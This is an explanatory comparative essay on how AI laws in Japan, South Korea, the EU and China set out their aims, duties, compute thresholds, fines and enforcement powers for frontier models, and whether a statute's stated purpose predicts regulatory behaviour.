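# Laws that promote AI and laws that prohibit risky AI: does a statute's stated purpose predict how frontier models are regulated?

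## What separates a law that promotes AI from a law that prohibits risky AI products?

Governments that legislate on artificial intelligence have mostly taken one of two approaches. Some pass laws to build up a national AI industry. These laws commit the state to plans, councils and research money, and contain few duties that a court could enforce against a company. Other governments extend product-safety law to AI. They ban some uses, set conditions for sellers, and let officials fine companies or take products off the market. Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, is a fairly pure example of an industry-building law. The best-known product-safety law for AI is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024.

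If Japanese officials come to think a company's AI model is dangerous, the government can study the problem and talk to the company. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English text, has one article on analysing cases where AI has infringed citizens' rights and giving guidance and advice in response, and another under which businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. It has no article on penalties, so a company that breaches its duty to cooperate faces none under the act.

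The European Commission, the EU's executive, can go a good deal further. Its strongest power, set out in *Article 93* of its online edition of the AI Act, is to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

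Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that category changes as the technology advances, EU legislators used a more stable one in the Act, the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that harm from them could spread at scale.

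Much of the argument over these laws confuses a statute's purpose clause with its operative provisions. The purpose clause is the article or preamble that states the law's aim, while the operative provisions create its duties, powers and penalties. A promotional framework statute is a law whose title or purpose clause states an aim of developing an industry, often through plans, councils and support, with few binding duties. A prohibitive product regulation treats a technology as a product, bans some uses, sets conditions for sale and lets authorities fine firms or withdraw products. One law can fit both labels, because the first depends largely on the law's stated aim and the second largely on its powers. South Korea's law comes close to fitting both.

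### Basic acts in Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI law follows a tradition of "basic acts", which Japanese and Korean legislators regularly pass. A basic act sets principles for a whole policy field, has the government draw up a plan, creates a council or headquarters to run it, and leaves most of the detail to other laws and to decrees. South Korea's "AI Framework Act" and "AI Basic Act" are the same law. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), and a translator's note explains that "basic act" would be the more literal title but "framework act" follows official Korean translation guidelines.

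According to a dictionary of legal terms excerpted in *「基本法」とは* ("What is a 'basic act'?"), a handout from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), a basic act has the same formal force as any other statute but takes precedence in character over other laws in its field. It often comes with a special body to push the policy forward, and it only rarely affects citizens' rights and duties directly. A companion MLIT table, *我が国の基本法一覧*, lists 38 basic acts up to December 2009, of which only the disaster management act of 1961 has penalties. The Atomic Energy Basic Act and the Food Safety Basic Act have none.

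Japan does not let people run reactors as they like, even if a basic act contains no penalties. The Cabinet Office's *基本法と個別法の性格について* (2010) explains that, in disability policy, the basic act sets the direction, while separate "individual acts" set out concrete rights and duties and the means of securing them. A missing penalty clause in a basic act is therefore weak evidence about how strictly the state polices a field, though it is better evidence where no individual act exists yet. In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case describes the AI act as a "fundamental law" of this type and the country's first directed expressly at AI. The firm interprets Article 10 as letting the government introduce more specific laws later.

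Basic acts bind the government. HGPI's *What Do Basic Acts Lead To?* (2020), a column from a Japanese health-policy think tank, traces them to the Fundamental Law of Education of 1947 and argues that they place legal as well as political obligations on the state, and that ministries use them to revise older statutes. Most articles of the Japanese AI act likewise require the national government to act, such as by funding research, sharing computing facilities, writing guidelines, and adopting a plan. The Prime Minister chairs the headquarters that drafts the plan.

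South Korea passed its first framework act in 1966, on small and medium enterprises. *A Study of Model Legislation* (Park, 2006) counted 43 framework acts, nearly half of them passed since 2000, and characterised most as norms of organisation rather than norms of action. Park also found no firm rule for when drafters call a law a framework act. Promotion acts and fostering acts often have the same contents, and the choice of title depends on the drafter's judgment. *「基本法類」の構造分析* (Miyazaki, 2017) likewise treats Japan's basic acts and promotion acts as one growing family, so the word "promotion" in the title of Japan's AI law matters little. *The Evolution of Korea's Basic Acts on Science and Technology* (Lee, Lee and Kim) traces Korea's science statutes from a promotion act of 1967 to a framework act of 2001, comparing them on plans, coordination, research programmes, training and budgets.

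The South Korean AI law begins like a law that promotes AI, but it also regulates AI. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026), opens with a master plan and a presidential council, followed by 17 articles about developing AI technology and fostering the industry. The later provisions cover transparency and safety duties, special responsibilities for "high-impact" AI, fact-finding investigations, penalties and administrative fines. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, criticizes the statute's "blunt regulatory triggers", a criticism that would not apply to Japan's law.

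Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that the act gave little detail on who had to do what until a presidential decree and guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) supplied it. MSIT has what lawyers call a dual mandate, because it is legally required both to promote the AI industry and to enforce the act.

### Product safety in the European Union

The EU's tradition grew out of trade in goods. Member states once kept each other's products out with differing technical rules, so they agreed on common ones. *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, from the European technology industry association Orgalim, dates the present method to the mid-1980s, when the EU began to put essential requirements in legislation and technical specifications in separate "harmonised standards". Engineers can then update a standard without legislators having to amend the law.

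In 2008 the EU consolidated this method as the New Legislative Framework. DG GROW (2024), the European Commission department for the internal market and industry, lists the framework's parts in training slides. Roughly, the law states what a product must achieve, and the manufacturer shows that the product meets those requirements, usually by following the harmonised standard. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and for some products an independent "notified body" has to take part. The manufacturer then puts on the CE marking and can sell the product across the EU. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can have unsafe ones corrected or withdrawn. The Commission describes one of the framework's founding acts as in effect a template for future product laws. The AI Act follows the framework closely for "high-risk" systems, with chapters on standards,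 conformity assessment, certificates and market surveillance.

This system depends on work that legislators don't control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and slow national set-up. Legislators responded by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

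A scheme built for toys and machinery fits frontier models poorly, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against. The AI Act puts them in a separate chapter and under a different authority. National authorities oversee most AI systems, while the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and delegates it to its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The AI Office also has different tools from the national authorities. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can appoint independent experts, demand access to a model and its source code, and then require changes.

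The word "prohibitive" overstates how the law treats these models. The Act sets no level of capability above which a model is illegal. Providers must document and evaluate their models and mitigate risks, and withdrawal under Article 93 is decided case by case. The outright bans apply to practices, meaning particular things people do with AI. The newest bans, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, start on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The recitals of the amending regulation leave providers free to develop the underlying image-making ability. Banned practices also carry a higher maximum fine. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts it at 7% of turnover or €35 million, more than double the maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

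### Purpose and power as two scales

AI laws differ in their stated aim, which ranges from promotion to protection, and in what they allow an authority to do to a company, which ranges from giving advice to imposing fines and forcing withdrawal. A law's stated aim does not determine how much power it gives the authority.

The EU is the best example of this because its purpose clause is not especially protective. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists the internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI before the protection of health, safety and rights. The 2026 amendment is based on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers the internal market, and the European Commission's *New Legislative Framework for Products* describes the general product rules as also aiming to improve that market. South Korea's clause, in CSET's translation, opens with human rights and dignity and mentions national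 competitiveness only at the end. From the purpose clauses alone, a reader might well guess that the Korean law is stricter.

Laws meant to promote and laws meant to protect can each have weak or strong powers. Japan's AI act has a promotional purpose and weak powers. South Korea's has a title about developing AI and a long chapter on supporting the industry, but also includes powers to investigate and fine. Japan's Food Safety Basic Act aims to protect people but has no penalties. Japan's disaster management act combines a protective purpose with sanctions. The EU AI Act also has sanctions, but it is a less clear example because its purpose clause includes both promotion and protection.

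### What a stated purpose might predict

People who say a law's purpose matters may mean that the purpose predicts regulators' behaviour, the intensity of enforcement or safety outcomes, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Regulator behaviour is how an agency uses its discretion, including the guidance it publishes, the thresholds it proposes, the money and staff it gives to supervision, and any grace period in which it holds back investigations or fines after a law takes effect. Most of this is written down. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that MSIT's draft decree came with the principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before fines. Japan's draft AI budget for 2026 gave 455.9 billion of 502.7 billion yen to strengthening development capabilities and 1.1 billion to governance, according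 to White & Case's summary. Both fit a promotional purpose, but neither shows what officials would do after a serious accident.

Enforcement intensity is how often and how hard a regulator acts, counted in inspections, information requests, orders, fines and withdrawals. The count means little unless we also know how many firms the regulator supervises and how long it has had its powers. Fines alone are a poor measure because enforcement can succeed without them. Under Article 93, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case without a fine. A count of zero is even harder to interpret, since it can result from good compliance, an understaffed office or a deliberate decision to wait.

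A safety outcome is harm that occurred or that someone prevented, not anything the regulator did. The usual proxies are injuries, losses, reported incidents and independent tests of a product. Incident reports are the hardest to interpret because the law itself changes how many there are. South Korea's act requires developers of very large models to monitor and respond to safety accidents and to submit the results of their risk management to the minister, according to a note from the law school at Taiwan's NYCU. Japan's act leaves it to the government to collect cases. If South Korea records more incidents than Japan, its AI may be more dangerous, or its records may be better. Harm that a rule prevented leaves no record under either law.

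A law's stated purpose may not predict how it is enforced, and strict enforcement may not improve safety. An authority may be unable to use its powers yet, as with the EU's postponed high-risk duties, or may choose not to use them. A country whose AI law has no penalties may still punish the same conduct under older statutes. A strict regulator may spend its effort on paperwork that prevents no harm. Even a close match between purpose and enforcement would not prove that the purpose clause shaped enforcement, because a parliament keen on growth is likely both to write a promotional clause and to fund only a small inspectorate.

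Frontier models add a difficulty because a handful of companies sell much the same models in many countries. If the Commission makes a provider strengthen a safeguard, the provider may well ship that change to users in Tokyo and Seoul, who would then be safer because of a law that does not apply to them.

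## What do the AI laws say they are for, and what do they require?

Four legal texts cover most of the range between promoting AI and controlling it: Japan's AI act of 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act in its January 2026 version, the EU AI Act, and the rules on generative AI that Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. Their titles differ clearly. Japan's is about promotion, South Korea's is about development and trust, the EU's refers to "harmonised rules", and China's refers to "management". Their purpose clauses are much more alike, because all four include some support for AI's growth and three also include protection from harm. China is the only one of the four where an authority checks an ordinary chatbot before the public can use it, although its purpose clause alone might suggest a fairly gentle law.

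### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Article 1 of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) is about promoting AI, which it describes as fundamental to Japan's economy and society. It names a basic plan and a strategic headquarters as the means of improving citizens' lives and achieving "the sound development of the national economy". The article does not mention safety, rights or risk.

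Harm first comes up in Article 3(4), the fourth of five basic principles. AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright, so transparency and other necessary measures "must be implemented", though the article does not specify by whom.

Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government. This is the act's only firm duty on private parties, since universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. It applies to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, with no threshold for size or capability, so a frontier laboratory has the same duty as a dentist with an AI booking tool. What businesses must do depends entirely on what officials ask for, and the act gives those officials no power to inspect a company or demand its documents.

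Article 16, which covers analysing harms and giving advice, comes closest to a supervisory power. It also tells the government to "take other necessary measures". That phrase almost certainly could not support an order to withdraw a model, because Japanese administrative law generally requires a specific statutory basis before an authority can restrict private rights, and the act has no procedure for orders. The phrase more plausibly covers publicity. The government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, lists "announcement" next to guidance and advice. A public finding could hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks or ministries, though the act attaches no consequence to one.

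The outline also states the motive more openly than the act does. It describes the problem as Japan "lagging behind in AI development and use" while many citizens worry about AI, and the goal as becoming the friendliest country in which to develop and use it. Existing laws are meant to deal with most of the harm, and the Japanese version of the outline names the Criminal Code.

### South Korea: rights first, then industry, then orders

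South Korea's Article 1 sounds more protective in CSET's English translation than in Korean. In the translation, the law aims to protect dignity and strengthen competitiveness through "essential regulations" for the sound development of AI and for trust. The Korean for that phrase (기본적인 사항) is closer to "basic matters", the same modest wording as in Japan's Article 1.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a 2021 bill already had this mixture of aims, pairing fostering AI with building trust, and by November 2024 a parliamentary subcommittee had 20 separate AI bills to merge into one. (OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the number as 19.) The resulting statute was, as ITIF notes, the first anywhere to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a set of regulations.

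The chapter on developing the industry had 14 articles when the National Assembly passed the act and has 17 in KLRI's current list. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's note on the amendment, describes the additions. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when buying goods and services. The state can pay some or all of the cost of AI tools for people who have trouble using them, and ministries can ask that a public venture fund plan investments in AI start-ups. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission, and the state can support them with money and infrastructure.

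The amendment also introduced a category of "AI-vulnerable groups", where vulnerability mostly means missing out on AI. The decree's list includes people with disabilities and people over 65. It also includes job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, because expensive, high-performance AI may be out of their reach. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the amendment also strengthened protection for these groups in impact assessments. Neither firm's account of the amendment mentions a new duty for developers of frontier models.

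The regulatory part covers three kinds of AI. "High-impact" AI can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, and is used in one of the fields listed in Article 2, which include energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending, transport and school assessment. A powerful model comes under these rules only when someone uses it in such a way, for example to screen loan applicants. A company has to check in advance whether its product qualifies, and can ask the minister to confirm. If it does, the company needs plans for managing risk and explaining results, measures to protect users, and human supervision. It must keep the records for five years and publish the main points. Companies only have to make efforts to carry out impact assessments, so these are voluntary in effect, but government buyers must prefer products that have had one.

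Companies offering generative AI must tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI, and must label the output. A machine-readable watermark is enough for most content, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise.

Article 32 is aimed at frontier AI. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks over a system's whole life, monitor safety incidents, and report to the minister. The act left the threshold to a presidential decree, which requires a system to meet three conditions. It must have been trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), apply cutting-edge technology, and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and seriously. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the standard yet, and that the government expected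 some to do so soon.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that a company can work out its total training compute from theory, statistical estimates or hardware logs. ITIF wants the Assembly to drop the threshold, arguing that computing power is a poor predictor of risk, and to have the national AI Safety Institute test systems already in use. The criticism has some force, since an efficiently trained model can be dangerous well below 10²⁶ operations. But a developer can estimate training compute before building the model, and testing after deployment finds problems only once people are already using the system.

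The fines are small, capped at KRW 30 million (about $20,000) in every case, and for frontier AI they are also indirect. A company that fails to notify users, or a foreign company that fails to appoint a required Korean representative, risks a fine straight away. For breaches of Article 32, the labelling rules or the high-impact safety duties, MSIT must first investigate and order the company to stop or correct the violation, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

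One of the tests for needing a Korean representative is annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion. For a company with exactly that revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of the 3% that a model provider risks in the EU. The ministry's real power is the order, but the penalty for defying it is the same small fine. A large developer might still obey because openly defying a ministry is bad for business. MSIT has also put most investigations and fines on hold for at least a year from January 2026.

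Unlike the EU Act, the Korean act bans no uses of AI, and some legislators consider it too weak on dangerous models. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the People Power Party's Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no proper safety regime for such models, even though Article 32 was meant for the most powerful systems. Other bills would loosen the law, for instance by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. Further changes will probably be made to the same statute. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that in November the National AI Strategy Committee chose to amend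 the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security.

### The EU: uptake of AI, and fines of up to 7%

Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists more aims than any of the other three purpose clauses. The Act is meant to improve the internal market, "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and support innovation.

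The EU AI Act backs its promotional language with some operative provisions. Each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI before they sell it, and small companies get lower maximum fines. But the chapter on supporting innovation had seven of the Act's original 113 articles, while the industry chapter of the Korean act takes up more than a third of that law.

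Deloitte's *인공지능(AI) 시대의 새로운 국면, AI 규제와 기업 리스크 관리 전략* (2024) sorts the EU AI Act's rules into four levels of risk. The Act bans uses in the top level. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess loans or eligibility for public benefits. The third covers systems like chatbots, which mainly have to disclose that they are AI. The bottom level covers spam filters and most other AI, with almost no duties attached.

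Article 5 contains the bans, eight in the original text:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling;
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
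- sorting people by biometric data to infer things like race or political opinions;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

The newest bans, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, come on top of these.

In the EU, high-risk systems will need risk management, suitable training data, logs, technical documentation, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, but not before December 2027. Korea's duties for high-impact systems took effect in January 2026. For a company that sells hiring software, the Korean statute with "development" in its title is therefore, on paper, the stricter AI law today. EU data-protection and discrimination law still applies to that software.

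The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

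The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of South Korea's. A common estimate for the main training run of a standard language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable internal values and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the EU figure and about a quarter of the Korean one. Later training adds to the total, but would have to quadruple it before the model reached 10²⁶.

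The two thresholds also work differently. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have systemic risk. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. In South Korea, Article 32 doesn't cover a model below 10²⁶, however capable it is. A model above 10²⁶ must still meet the other two conditions, and the ministry has to show that the article applies.

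The fines widen the gap further. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €3.5 billion for a banned practice and €1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Korean maximum for the same company would be about $20,000. The EU also has a lower tier, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

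### China: "healthy development" and a check before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which rank below a statute, took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Article 1 lists their aims, starting with the "healthy development" and standardised application of generative AI, followed by national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. It also names four parent laws, three on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and one that promotes science and technology.

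Several articles of the Chinese measures resemble the Japanese act. Under them, the state encourages innovation, shared computing resources and public training data, and treats development and security as equally important. The measures apply only to generative AI offered to the public, whereas the EU and South Korea look at computing power. A Chinese company or university can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without falling under them.

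The rules become strict at release. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots, which must complete a registration process run by the CAC before launch. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions that it should not answer.

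Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion. A model could pass and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Strict control before release therefore may not address the dangers usually discussed in Western debates about frontier AI, although regulators could use the same process to block a model for reasons other than its political content.

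After release, providers must stop illegal content when they discover it, correct the model and report the matter. During an inspection, they must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works. A public draft in April 2023 included fines of up to RMB 100,000. The final version dropped them, and Article 21 instead refers to the penalties in the parent laws. The heaviest are in the personal information law, which allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual turnover. Where the parent laws have no suitable penalty, authorities can warn a provider, order corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

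### The four texts side by side

| | Stated purpose | Binding duties on companies | Strongest power | Largest fine | Regulator's other job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan**, act of 2025 | Promote AI research and use; better lives and a sound economy | Cooperate with government measures | Guidance, advice, possibly publicity | None | The headquarters drafts the national plan to promote AI |
| **South Korea**, AI Basic Act | Protect rights and dignity, improve quality of life, strengthen competitiveness | User notices and labels; safety duties for high-impact AI; risk management and reporting at 10²⁶ operations and above | Order to stop or correct a violation | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | MSIT funds and promotes the AI industry |
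| **EU**, AI Act | Improve the internal market, promote uptake, protect health, safety and rights, support innovation | Bans; high-risk rules (postponed); documentation for general-purpose models; risk duties, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 7% of turnover or €35 million; 3% or €15 million for model providers | The Commission also funds AI research and computing and encourages uptake |
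| **China**, 2023 measures | Healthy development and standardised use, national security, public interest, lawful rights | Security assessment and filing for public services; lawful training data; content controls | Keep a service from launching, or suspend it | None of their own; up to RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover under the personal information law | The CAC polices online content; other issuing agencies develop industry |

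South Korea's purpose clause puts rights and dignity first, but the law's powers over frontier AI are the second weakest of the four. The titles match the strength of the laws' powers more closely. The weakest law has "promotion" in its title, the next has "development" and "trust", and the two strongest have "rules" and "management". This is weak evidence that titles predict powers in general, because there are only four texts, they make a useful comparison partly because they differ so much, and drafters choose titles fairly freely. The titles probably predict better than the purpose clause because they reflect the drafters' legal tradition, which also shaped the powers they thought to include.

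The laws differ even less in the last column of the table than in their purpose clauses. In all four places, the people who supervise AI companies also have some responsibility for the technology's growth, or work next to people who do. The clearest case is MSIT, which has a mandate to do both. The European Commission splits the work between units of its AI Office. China's lead regulator mainly controls information, but the economic planning commission and the industry ministry were among the agencies that issued the measures with it.

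Suppose a US company offers the model from the compute example as a public chatbot, and officials then learn that it gives real help to people attacking hospital networks. In Japan, the company would have had nothing to file before launch, and the government could advise it to fix the problem. The EU would already have the company's notification and risk assessment. It could ask the company to strengthen its safeguards or take the model off the market, and fine it up to 3% of turnover if it refused. China would have kept the chatbot from the public until it passed the required assessment, and could suspend it afterwards.

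In South Korea, the model's 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations put it below the Article 32 threshold, and a general chatbot is not high-impact AI. MSIT could still penalise the company for a missing user notice or order it to label its output, but Korean officials would have to rely on older laws to deal with the attacks themselves, much as Japanese officials would.

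## How could a sentence about purpose change what a regulator does?

A purpose clause imposes no duties, so no company can break it or be fined under it. It can change how a regulator treats AI companies only by influencing the people who read it. Judges may use it to interpret an unclear provision, and officials may use it to decide what their job is. Politicians can quote it when they complain about those officials, and companies can treat it as a sign of how strict the regulator will be.

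### Unclear provisions in court

The effect on judges is the easiest to document because judges publish their reasons. Stack (2019) argues in *The Enacted Purposes Canon* that the US Supreme Court has for decades followed a rule of interpretation, or "canon", without naming it. The rule is that a court rejects any reading of a provision that would defeat the purposes Congress wrote into the law.

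Stack's main example is *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. The act gave tax credits to people who bought insurance on "an Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states had left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and opponents of the act argued that people there could get no credits. The phrase on its own seems to support them, but the Court ruled that people in those states could get the credits. It reasoned that without them many people would not buy insurance, premiums would rise, and the market might collapse, which Congress had designed the act to prevent. "We cannot interpret federal statutes to negate their own stated purposes," the Court wrote.

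The canon only rules out readings and does not require judges to choose the one that best serves the purpose. A purpose clause by itself also gives a regulator no powers, a limit that US telecoms regulators have run into. Stack uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer to show how a stated purpose can change what a rule covers. A rule against sleeping in a train station applies to a commuter who dozes off between trains. If the rule states that its purpose is to stop people using the station as a hotel or home, it no longer applies to the commuter.

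Stack expects the canon to favour the public, because Congress tends to state broad public aims even when it hides favours for particular industries in the detail. That argument is weaker for promotional framework statutes, whose stated aim may be the growth of an industry. For example, if Japanese officials read "other necessary measures" in their AI act broadly enough to justify a harsh step against a company, the company's lawyers could cite the act's purpose to challenge it.

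The EU's Court of Justice reads laws in a similar way, according to *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, 2013), co-written by a judge on the court. The treaties are vague and EU laws have 24 equally valid language versions, so the wording alone often doesn't settle a case, and judges look at the law's context and aims. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court read "data concerning health" broadly, to cover every aspect of a person's physical and mental health, because the directive aimed to protect private life. The court reads exceptions narrowly so that they don't undermine the general rule. When a law's equally important aims conflict, it decides which should prevail using the principle of proportionality, which roughly means asking whether a measure goes further than it needs to.

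*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) predicts that this method will favour AI companies. Article 79 of the Act lets a national authority order a high-risk system off the market. Gill-Pedro argues that the Act's primary aim is the single market and that protecting rights is closer to a condition on that aim. On this reading, a withdrawal order is an exception to a company's right to sell throughout the EU, so the court would probably interpret the power narrowly and require the authority to show that its order was necessary. The authority would also have to overcome a legal presumption that a system built to the official standards complies with the Act.

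Gill-Pedro admits that this argument is partly speculation, and it does not apply well to frontier models, because it depends on one member state blocking a product that can be sold in the others. The Commission's power over general-purpose models applies across the whole EU, so using it does not divide the market, though a company could still argue that an order was disproportionate. There is also disagreement about how the court interprets laws. Petric thinks it is misleading to call the court "teleological", meaning that it interprets laws by their purpose. He prefers "contextualist", because the court's most characteristic arguments concern how a provision fits into the rest of the legal system. On this view, the purpose stated in Article 1 is one of many parts of the context the court considers.

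A purpose clause with many aims also rules out few interpretations. Article 1 of the EU Act mentions both health and innovation, so almost any interpretation serves at least one of its aims. Japan's narrower clause might rule out more, but the Japanese act imposes so few duties that companies have little to sue over.

### What the ministry counts

Most of a regulator's decisions never reach a court, so a stated purpose may matter more through its influence on which ministry gets the law than through court rulings. A law to develop an industry tends to go to officials who already support that industry. The causation can also be reversed, when a ministry drafts a bill and writes a purpose that suits it. South Korea's AI Basic Act went to MSIT, which had long funded technology.

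A law that gives an agency several goals without ranking them creates what researchers call "priority goal ambiguity", which lets officials decide which goal comes first. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on how agencies use this leeway. The US Forest Service has legal duties to protect wildlife, soil and water as well as to produce timber, and it has traditionally put timber first. Personnel policy largely decided which purpose counted, because the agency kept its scattered rangers to that priority by hiring suitable people, weeding out nonconformists during training, and moving rangers around before they became too attached to local communities.

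Measurement can have the same effect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who pays a worker partly for measured results. Raising the pay for results on one task makes the worker put more effort into it, but also draws effort away from any other tasks that compete for the worker's time. The paper's best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics say would make them drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

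In a simple version of the model with two tasks, the wage is

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂,

where β is fixed pay, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the bonuses per unit of result. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is in effect zero, and every increase in α₁ moves effort out of the second task. The best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus at all, even for the task that the employer can measure perfectly well.

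For a regulator, the legislature plays the part of the employer, and the "pay" is mostly budgets, careers and praise. Suppose a ministry has 100 staff to divide between promoting AI and making it safe. Suppose also that the public benefit from each task is the square root of the number of people working on it, so that each extra person helps a little less. The best split is 50–50. But legislators see all the results of promotion, such as the number of start-ups funded, and only a fraction *k* of the results of safety work, because accidents that never happen leave no record. A ministry that wants to look as good as possible will choose the staff numbers P (promotion) and S (safety) that maximise

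√P + *k*√S, where P + S = 100.

The solution is S/P = *k*². If legislators see half of the safety results, the ministry puts 20 people on safety. If they see a fifth, it puts about 4 on safety, even if nobody in the ministry is corrupt or careless. The public benefit from safety work is then almost three quarters lower than under the even split.

The legislature could fix the problem by giving safety its own staff, whom the ministry cannot move. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and Carrigan and Poole report that US agencies that combine regulation with other missions tend to score worse on meeting their goals. The drawback of separate teams is that promoters and inspectors stop sharing information. Legislators could also give promotion results less credit. If each promotion result counted only as much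 as a safety result, the ministry would return to a 50–50 split, though in the full model people would also work less hard overall.

A better purpose clause would not fix this drift, because the clause does not change what legislators can see. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration is a protective agency with no industry to promote, but it has spent much more time on safety rules than on health rules, because accidents are easier to identify than diseases that take decades to develop. The drift can also go towards caution. After a widely reported AI accident, legislators would clearly see safety failures but not the growth that an overcautious ministry had prevented.

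### Complaints and expectations

A purpose clause gives people outside the regulator something to quote. In Japan, a member of parliament can use Article 1 to ask the Prime Minister why companies are still slow to adopt AI, while a member worried about a dangerous model would have to start from the fourth of the act's basic principles. In the EU, both members could quote Article 1 of the AI Act. When both sides can quote the same clause, the advantage probably goes to whoever complains most persistently. That is usually the companies, since most of the people a model might harm in future don't know that they are at risk. Gill-Pedro describes the Commission's call in September 2025 for "an innovation-friendly rulebook" and considerable pressure on the bodies that write AI standards not to burden companies unduly.

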